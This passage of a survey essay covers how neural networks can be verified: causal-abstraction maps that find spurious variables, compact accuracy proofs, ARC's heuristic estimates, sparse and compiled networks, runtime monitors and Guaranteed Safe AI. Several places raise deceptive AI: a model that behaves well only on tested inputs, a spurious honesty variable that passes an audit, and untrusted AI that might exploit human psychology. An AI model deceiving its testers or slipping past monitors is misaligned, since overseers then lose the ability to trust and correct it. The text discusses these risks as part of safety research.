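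The second case, unlike the first, involves a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable that records whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one that passed this swap test.

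Two checks suggest that the variable is spurious. In the first, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. The additions with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the same check put each sentence in the region that matched its own output. In the second, they removed the plane from the activations, and Llama's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama might also still store a carry in a form that linear maps can't find.

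An unused direction doesn't by itself make a map wrong, though. The second adder never uses its second activation, so deleting it would leave every ordinary output the same but make *s* impossible to recover. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps that depend on unused directions are illusions, and Wu and colleagues replied that they need not be. The adder shows why this is hard to settle, because *s* is present in the activations but the network never uses it separately from *c*.

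### Restricting the map, or charging for it

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem long before it came up for neural networks. They argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its mappings also meet the causal requirement.

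They accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if, under some map, every intervention has the effect the algorithm specifies. The map can be however strange, because it still gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But a strange map lacks explanatory value. A good explanation should predict what the network does with untried inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging each pair, we expect the child to cope with pairs of arrows too, and the same test applies to a network. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would still succeed on changed versions of a task.

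This is a sensible test, and the lookup tables for names fail it. But the parasite features worked on new sentences of the same kind, so success on a held-out test set isn't enough. The new inputs must differ in ways that would break a spurious link, and choosing them requires some idea of what that link might be.

A stricter remedy is to choose the map before looking at the results. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms. The map keeps the activations that remain, so it isn't learned and can't contain a look-up table. However, a map of this kind would miss the variable *s* in the second adder.

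Others would allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any network is a perfect explanation of itself. In that case the map is trivial, but the algorithm is as complicated as the network. In the 2025 theorem the algorithm can be simple, but the map contains the answers. A useful explanation needs both to be short. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore adds two description lengths, one for structure, which depends only on the model, and one for alignment, which covers interpreting the model's parts. The second depends on who is interpreting, so two people can assign different lengths to the same explanation.

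Penalizing complex maps would rule out look-up tables, but probably not parasite features, whose maps are almost as simple as rotations. Sutter and colleagues also recall that researchers had the same dispute about probes, small programs trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. The rotations' results on the Pythia models seem more trustworthy to them because the accuracy rises as the model learns the task, but they admit they can't formally justify this intuition.

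### Why a free choice is harmless in refinement

Nobody restricts or penalizes the choice of state relation in a refinement proof. Lynch and Vaandrager proved that a suitable relation exists for every true refinement claim about specifications like the page allocator's, so the method can prove all such claims. The 2025 theorem is similar in that it guarantees a map whenever the network gives the right outputs. This is a serious problem for causal abstraction, because the existence of a map is then no evidence about how the network computes those outputs.

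The reason is that the two methods are used to establish different kinds of claim. A refinement theorem is about observable behaviour, and its statement doesn't include the state relation. A causal abstraction result is that the network computes *s* in a particular place. The map is part of this claim about the mechanism, which would have no definite meaning without it.

The theorem's fifth assumption is that the network already solves the task, so its observable behaviour agrees with the algorithm before anyone looks for a map. Causal abstraction can therefore add only information about the network's internals, and an unrestricted map adds none. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions may not show where the network represents each variable, which is why stricter definitions assign every variable its own block of the network.

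This is a practical danger for a concept such as honesty. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model's answers follow from an internal variable for what the model believes. With a sufficiently flexible alignment map, the auditor could find such a variable in a model that has none, and every swap would still give the predicted result. A mistaken alignment map can therefore pass the test, whereas a mistaken state relation in seL4 would make the proof fail.

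### Sampled swaps

The step condition in a simulation proof covers every pair of related states that satisfies the invariants, while interchange interventions usually cover only a sample. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the match on the pairs researchers tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

Researchers can make the sample more demanding by including interventions on the parts of the network that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Ordinary swaps don't test whether those parts matter. The error measure in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes such interventions, and an explanation scores worse if they change the output.

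If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all give the predicted output, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such swaps fail. Researchers who check the results as they go and stop when satisfied need a more careful calculation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops evaluations that stay valid when researchers stop this way.

But 0.3 per cent is high for a step that a longer argument uses repeatedly. If failures were independent, a thousand uses at that rate would include at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. The bound also applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker can choose the inputs.

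## Proofs built from partial explanations of a network

Unlike a sample of interchange interventions, a proof can cover every input. The obvious way to prove a claim about a network is to run it on every input, but this is impossible for images or paragraphs of text. Refinement proofs avoid this by using invariants and steps that fit together exactly. Trained networks seem to have neither, because any account of how one works leaves some small terms unexplained.

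Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use such incomplete accounts in proofs anyway. Their theorems have the form

accuracy of the network ≥ *b*.

Proving this for *b* = 0 takes no work, and running the network on every input gives the best possible *b*. An explanation of the network should make it possible to prove a useful *b* with far less work than brute force.

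Each proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the weights and a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. People write the argument once, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. The program uses the explanation to skip cases, and for everything the explanation doesn't cover, it assumes the values that would lower accuracy the most.

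A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false theorem. It only lowers *b*, much as a wrong state relation only makes a refinement proof fail.

### The largest of four numbers

The networks in the experiment receive a list of four numbers from 0 to 63 and have to return the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, few enough to check by brute force, which would not have been feasible with five numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 0.9992.

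Each network is a very small transformer with a single attention head. The head gives every number in the list a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information about the numbers in those proportions. In the trained networks, the score rises by about 1.24 whenever a number is larger by 1. The shares grow exponentially with the scores, so each number gets about *e*^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the list 7, 5, 9, 8, this gives:

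| Number | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 6.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% | 21.0% |

The rest of the network copies the number that receives attention to the output. Attention to a 9 raises the score of the answer "9" much more than the score of any other answer, so in this example the network returns 9. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01 per cent of lists.

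This explanation leaves out two small effects. A number's position in the list affects how much attention it gets, and the last number also influences the answer directly, bypassing the attention head. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy hardly changed. But neither effect is zero, so a proof has to allow for both.

### What each part of the explanation saves

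Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a shorter "sub-cubic" proof. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" refer to how the work grows with the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

The cubic proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. For the list 5, 7, 9, 8, a simpler list keeps the largest number and the last one and fills the other places with copies of a single number from the list, as in 5, 5, 9, 8 or 7, 7, 9, 8. If the network is right about every such simpler list, it is also right about the original, because a mixture of 5s and 7s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So the program only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. It also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position has little effect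 on the network's output.

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and proves an accuracy of at least 0.9531. It guarantees a correct output for every list it covers. On average, it fails to cover about 790,000 lists, while the networks get about 13,000 wrong.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention, almost regardless of the last number. If the largest number is 60, numbers well below it get almost no attention. The program can therefore treat those numbers as one group and assume the worst case within it. That leaves about 64² combinations of the largest and last numbers to check.

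Some variants also simplify the attention scores. The scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. The last number hardly affects the scores, so the rows are almost identical, and one typical row can replace the table if the program accounts for how much the other rows differ from it. A similar simplification works for the direct path.

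| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic with both simplifications | 0.610 | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder allowance for the difference | 0.000003 | 2²² |

The simplifications save no computation in this table because the program still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound these matrices with less computation, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how the matrices copy.

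A better explanation leads to a better bound. Among networks checked with the same kind of proof, those whose attention table was closer to a single repeated row tended to get a higher *b*. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof has to calculate because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force has to calculate 2³⁰, a score for each of the 64 answers to each list, while the cubic proof has to calculate about 2¹⁴.

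### Why small leftovers ruin a proof

Assuming the worst can weaken a guarantee even when the terms are well understood. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two quantities, and the largest number determines which of them is 10 and which is 0. The lead is always 10, but a program that saves time by finding the minimum of each quantity separately gets 0 + 0 = 0 and can't prove that the right answer is ahead. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the part that depends on the shared number from one quantity to the other before taking the minima. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.349 instead of 0.702.

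The trick works because they know how the two quantities are related, but nobody knows how the unexplained parts of a network are related to each other. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and the unexplained part adds 100 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1 in either direction, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of −10, so it fails even though the network is right. Calculating the actual total for every input would be brute force again.

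Multiplication makes the problem worse. The attention table is the product of four matrices. Replacing the finished table with one row causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first saves more work, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the proved accuracy useless. The bounds on rounding errors grew from layer to layer for the same reason.

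Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless noise. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation, or at least none that people could understand, for why the noise doesn't build up. If they are right, even an excellent account of a deep network's main mechanism may not yield a short proof, though the networks they studied had only one layer.

The seL4 proof avoids this difficulty because its invariants hold without exception after every operation, leaving no remainder for the next step to handle. One invariant is that every reference points to an object of the expected type. If this held for only 99.9 per cent of references, one bad reference could corrupt the kernel, and the proof would guarantee nothing from then on. The developers could also change the C code when an invariant failed. By contrast, the rule that attention grows with size describes what training happened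 to produce, and it is only nearly true.

### Other tasks and larger networks

Bounds on accuracy can also expose a wrong explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that receive two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and have to return the result of doing one after the other. Researchers had already published two different explanations of how such networks do this.

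Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that neither explanation included. In an idealised network with this symmetry, the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a single run gives the margin for every pair. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. A pair counts as proved if the margin is larger than this bound.

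The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but proved nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not work the way they had described. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed an accuracy of only 0 per cent for every network.

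They also repeated the interventions that had seemed to support that earlier explanation on a network for which it can't be true, and the results again seemed to support it. A good bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than these interventions were. A bound of 0 is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may be partly right and the proof built from it too crude. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is.

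The networks that find the largest number contain only attention, whereas most transformers also have layers of ordinary neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed such a layer in networks that add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They found that the layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of 512 rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron.

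In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error of this approximation is between 3 and 5 per cent, but the bounds they could prove without running the layer on every input were between 48 and 70 per cent. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so the errors partly cancel, but the team had no computationally efficient way to account for this. The proved bound is more than ten times the actual error, even though the layer is one of the best understood in any network.

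Later work covers more realistic networks by proving properties other than overall accuracy. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give a method for proving that, after a certain fixed text, no further text up to a given length changes a transformer's output. They tested the method on a one-layer transformer that includes ordinary neurons and other standard parts.

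Two works prove that an explanation holds throughout a region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, that provably remain faithful to the network under every small change to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained transformers and can prove, for example, that an attention head attends most to the same few tokens for all inputs near a given one.

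Such a proof can correct a judgement based on one input. In an example from the same work, two attention heads seem equally important when researchers remove them, and a standard measure of sensitivity suggests that the first matters more. But when the input changes slightly, only the second head shifts its attention to follow the relevant token, and removing it makes the network easier to attack. These guarantees cover only where a head attends near known inputs, and a network can attend to the same tokens throughout a region and still give a wrong answer.

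Proofs of overall accuracy need an account of the whole mechanism. Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest groups that produced such accounts, long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

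### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the experiment on finding the largest of four numbers, is trying to avoid assuming the worst case. Its researchers presume that unexplained terms are unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 terms of size 0.1, they would estimate a total of about 1, instead of the worst-case 10, and conclude that the answer is probably right. They would revise the estimate if someone showed that the terms always have the same sign.

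*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) shows how much computation this could save. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all met, and each is met for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by running the network on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

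If the three conditions in the example always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. The method gives up the protection of a worst-case proof, which would have allowed for this. Even if the estimate is correct, a catastrophe remains possible, whereas a refinement theorem rules out a forbidden behaviour.

Unlike ordinary testing, the estimation method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and 520 have this property. A tester would estimate 52 per cent overall. ARC's method starts at 50 per cent by default and treats every unchecked number as unrelated to the checked ones, so the estimate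 barely moves. Winer wants to treat a network's untested inputs the same way because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

The presumptions need not be true, and Winer concedes that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". He answers that whenever a presumption fails, some structure explains the failure, and someone can add that structure to the estimate. These additions don't have to be readable by people. Neyman and colleagues expect that an explanation of a network may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm would process it instead of a person.

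ARC's main result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. Their algorithm describes each layer's activations by their averages, how they vary together, and some measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It uses this to calculate the same description for the next layer. For instance, if a neuron's sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of max(0, sum) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

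In theory, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer, if the layers are wide enough and the permitted error is small. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the advantage shrank as the networks got deeper:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling, for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
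| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling in the most detailed version tested |

The method is especially good at rare events. With about as many operations as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. Sampling would usually not have produced a single such event. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Jacob Hilton notes that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling does.)

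Depth seems to weaken the result less here than in a worst-case proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that for networks with *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons, the squared error grows no faster than (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *K* is the level of detail the algorithm tracks. For a fixed *K*, doubling the depth multiplies this limit by the constant 2^*K*, whereas a worst-case bound can double with every added layer. The presumption is justified here because random weights are unrelated.

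Training changes this because it adjusts the weights together to produce a particular behaviour. Relationships that the algorithm can ignore in a random network may then determine the output. Hilton compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method that updates the explanation with every change to the weights during training. ARC doesn't have one yet. Winer writes that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem involving this kind of structure.

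Following a network's training may also be necessary for security. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing except what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no analysis of the finished weights could find the hidden structure. A worst-case proof about the network would still be true, though probably useless, while a heuristic estimate could assign high confidence to a wrong answer. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it.

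In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets behind the programme. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the approach fails, he says, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

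## Building the correspondence in, or enclosing the network

After ordinary training, people have to search the network for a state relation that may not exist. Engineers can avoid the search by deciding before training where the network will represent a variable, or by training a network whose connections are simple enough to read. They can also leave the network unexplained and prove something about the system around it.

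### Compiling a program into weights

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. One such program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text x a x b, the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The compiled network marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks, with equal weight, over all positions up to and including the current one, which gives the fraction.

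Tracr assigns each program variable its own place among the activations, so the state relation is known from the network's construction. However, Tracr has no machine-checked proof like CompCert's, and some of its operations are only approximate because attention always gives every position some weight. The approach also severely limits what the networks can do, since someone must first write the program, and nobody can write one that recognises pedestrians. Researchers mainly use compiled networks to test interpretability methods, because the correct explanation is known in advance.

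### Training a network to match an algorithm

Geiger and his co-workers introduced interchange intervention training in 2022. Distributed alignment search adjusts a map to fit a finished network, whereas this method fixes the map in advance and adjusts the network, so the map can't hide a look-up table. For the sum *a* + *b* + *c*, the designers might decide that one activation must hold *a* + *b*. During training they copy that activation from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), and change the weights until the output is 12, which is the algorithm's result for (4 + 5) + 3.

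If every possible swap gave the predicted output, the algorithm would be an exact causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers train and test on samples of swaps, so they measure the match rather than prove it. In the original experiments, the method beat the alternatives without reducing accuracy, but the tasks were small and had a known structure that the algorithm could supply. For a pedestrian detector, the designers could reserve an activation for "pedestrian" and train it on labelled images, so its meaning would come from the labels.

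### Sparse networks

A network with few connections can be easier to interpret, even if its designers had no particular algorithm in mind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

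They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform each of 20 simple tasks. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

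A weight of 0 transmits nothing, whatever the input, so the network's construction guarantees that one can list everything that directly affects a neuron. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that matter for the task. To test the circuit, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside it at its average value and found that the model still performed the task. A proof, however, would have to cover every value that the other 32 connections can carry. Some of the neurons also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

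Another circuit determines whether a list is nested and so needs two closing brackets. An attention head averages a detector for opening brackets over the text so far, much as the Tracr program averages its marks for "x". A second head classifies the list as nested if the average is above a threshold. But the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, which is above the threshold, but two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is below it. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause errors, and they did. The same lists caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit showed that the network computes something different from the specification "count the brackets".

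Sparsity makes models more readable, but for a given total size, sparser models are worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Llama 3. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one by training maps between their activations, with preliminary results. These are alignment maps, so they may again be partly responsible for a good match.

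Later research looks at single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. The evidence for these explanations is also empirical.

### A speed limiter

The seL4 proof holds for any user program because it assumes nothing about what user programs do. A proof can treat a neural network the same way. Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. Every half second, the network requests an acceleration, and a small conventional program, the speed limiter, either passes the request on or applies the brakes.

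Let *v* be the car's speed and *d* the distance to the obstacle. If the brakes reduce the speed by at least *b* every second, the car can stop within *v*²/(2*b*). The limiter has to maintain the invariant

*v*²/(2*b*) < *d*.

The worst request is the car's maximum acceleration, *A*. If *T* is the time between decisions, the limiter passes a request on only if

*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) < *d*.

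The first two terms are the distance the car would cover before the next decision, and the last is its braking distance afterwards. Take *b* = 5 and *A* = 2 (in metres per second squared), with *T* = 0.5 seconds and a network that always requests full acceleration:

| Time | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Braking distance | Distance needed to pass the request on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
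| 0 s | 20 m/s | 60 m | 40 m | 54.4 m | Pass on |
| 0.5 s | 21 m/s | 49.8 m | 44.1 m | 59.2 m | Brake |
| 1 s | 18.5 m/s | 39.9 m | 34.2 m | 47.5 m | Brake |

The proof has two cases. If the limiter passes on a request, it has checked that the invariant will still hold at the next decision. If it brakes, the braking distance shrinks by at least the distance the car travels. In the table, both are 9.9 metres. So if the invariant is true at the start, it stays true, and the car never hits the obstacle.

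The proof assumes nothing about the network's requests. It therefore still holds after retraining, or if an attacker controls the network. It does make four assumptions about everything else:

- The obstacle doesn't move towards the car.
- The brakes and the engine stay within the limits *b* and *A*.
- The limiter runs on time.
- The measured distance is never greater than the true one, and the measured speed is never too low.

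This is an assume-guarantee argument. Each component keeps its guarantee as long as its assumptions hold, and other components have to guarantee those assumptions. For example, CompCert could preserve the behavior of the limiter's code, and an operating system could reserve processor time for it. If two components each behave well only because the other does, the argument is circular and both could fail together. Proofs usually avoid this by letting each component rely only on what the other has done so far.

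The guarantee covers only safety, so a limiter that always braked would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't rule out a collision with a driver behind who fails to stop.

### Monitors, shields and certificates

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A main controller performs the task, a monitor watches it, and a simple backup controller takes over when necessary. The backup has to be safe but needn't be good at the task. The difficult part is finding the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, because the monitor must switch before the system leaves them.

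If a system has finitely many states, a program can calculate which of them are safe. It starts with all states that aren't crashes, removes those from which a crash or a removed state is unavoidable, and repeats until nothing changes. A shield then blocks only the actions that would leave this safe set. For example, suppose a car on a row of cells can change its speed by at most one cell per step. At speed 3, it must move at least two cells in the next step. With one free cell ahead, it crashes at once. With two, it survives that step but is then at speed 2 with no free cells, so it crashes in the following one. With three, it can brake to 2, then 1, then 0. If the car is at speed 2 with four free cells, the shield allows it to brake or keep its speed but not to accelerate.

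Real systems have continuous states, which engineers can divide into ranges to get a finite model. With 20 variables and 10 ranges for each, the model has 10²⁰ states. The model is also only approximate, so it has to meet a stricter requirement than the real system. If the model's temperature is always within half a degree of the real one, a proof that the model stays below 24.5 degrees shows that the real system stays below 25.

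A certificate is a function whose existence proves the property without listing states. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train neural networks as certificates. For example, suppose a system turns the state (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, *x*/2) at every step. A function *V* proves that the system settles at (0, 0) if *V* is 0 there, is positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed percentage with every step.

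Training on sample states might suggest *V* = |*x*| + |*y*|. After one step its value is |*y*| + |*x*|/2, which is lower unless *x* is 0. Random samples almost never have an *x* of exactly 0, so this candidate could pass a great many tests. An SMT solver, which searches all states, finds the counterexample (0, 1): the next state is (1, 0), and *V* is 1 both times. The training program adds the counterexample to its samples and tries again. The function |*x*| + 1.4|*y*| works, because it falls by at least 28 per cent at each step. (Both candidates are tiny neural networks, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).)

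Nobody has to trust the training, just as nobody has to trust the program that suggests registers to CompCert's checker. The method also resembles other parts of refinement proofs. Abate lists ranking functions, which decrease at every step and so prove that a program finishes. Compiler proofs use a whole number for the same purpose, to rule out endless unmatched steps.

Certificates can also handle random disturbances. Suppose *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. If *V* starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent.

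One can train a controller and its certificate together. But the solver needs a full mathematical model of the system, including the controller, and has the same size limits as other neural network verifiers.

### Where the distance comes from

The speed limiter depends on a measured distance, which may itself come from a neural network. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the obstacle, and a camera network reports 60 metres. Braking now would still prevent a collision, but the limiter passes on a request to accelerate. Half a second later, the car is about 35 metres away and needs 44 metres to stop. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the measured distance is accurate.

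Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to guard AI components with simpler, well-understood ones, but they recognise that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Radar or laser sensors could measure distance instead, but they can miss things too, and a second sensor helps less than it seems to if fog affects both the laser and the camera.

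The limiter could subtract a margin from every reading. Proving that the margin is large enough requires a formal account of which distance is correct for which image, which brings back the problem of defining concepts in pixels. Tests can estimate how often the margin is too small, but even a small error rate matters. At two readings per second, one error in 10 million readings would mean an error about every 58 days of continuous driving.

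It is even less clear what a program enclosing a chatbot would check. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots than for control and robotics, because it depends on context. A conventional program can limit which files an AI agent opens or how much money it spends, but it has no comparable check for whether advice will harm the reader.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

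Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply this kind of proof to much more general AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

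For the speed limiter, the world model is the equations for speed and distance, and the specification is that the car never hits the obstacle. The proposal is much more ambitious when the world model has to include people, economies or living cells.

The proof is useful only if the world model allows everything that can really happen:

*B*(world) ⊆ *B*(model).

This is refinement with reality as the lowest layer. Nobody can prove it, because reality has no formal semantics, so people have to test it. A model that allows anything satisfies it easily, but nothing useful follows from such a model. The car's world model avoids both problems because the single number *b* covers all the details of tyres and brake pads that matter.

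Andrew Dickson doubts that such models exist for most of what matters. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that people will at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Engineers estimate the forces on a bridge and add tolerances, but they don't prove that it will stand, and no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. The seL4 proofs have largely closed the first two gaps for one kernel, but no proof closes the third.

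Among several replies from supporters, Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set an upper limit on the probability of harm. This corrects a misreading but doesn't answer Dickson's main objection. A proved probability of one in a billion is calculated within the model, so it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, says its supporters want to design systems whose safety can be proved, and don't claim to guarantee arbitrary properties. He also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that engineers' models rest on it. A participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that engineers use separate approximations for each application, often take them from measurements, and overbuild to suppress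 effects they can't model. The critic's argument is stronger, because the limiter's proof needs a reliable value for *b* on a wet road, and people get that from brake tests, not from particle physics.

Another commenter accepts that a program can be proved secure against attack but asks how to prove that it never harms anything else. The program might send a sequence of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the world model would have to include that server and every other system the program can reach.

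People are the hardest case to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to interact with directly, because it could exploit human psychology. A critic replies by asking how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. A model in which people may react in any way is sound, but it can't rule out any harmful reaction. Limiting what such an AI can send out is more promising. Omohundro describes a form of proof-carrying code in which the sender is an untrusted AI that delivers designs as well as programs. This works for products with a formal specification.

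A guarantee depends on its assumptions, and runtime monitoring can check whether they still hold. Suppose the limiter's proof assumes that the brakes achieve 5 metres per second squared, but a monitor measures 3. The braking distance from 20 metres per second is then 67 metres instead of 40, so the car should slow down long before it detects an obstacle. Another critic, also replying to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, overlooks these assumptions in calling runtime monitoring an excellent idea but entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

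### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple led it at first. Its original aim, according to ARIA (2025), was to build "gatekeeper" AI that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI agents. ARIA planned to demonstrate this AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

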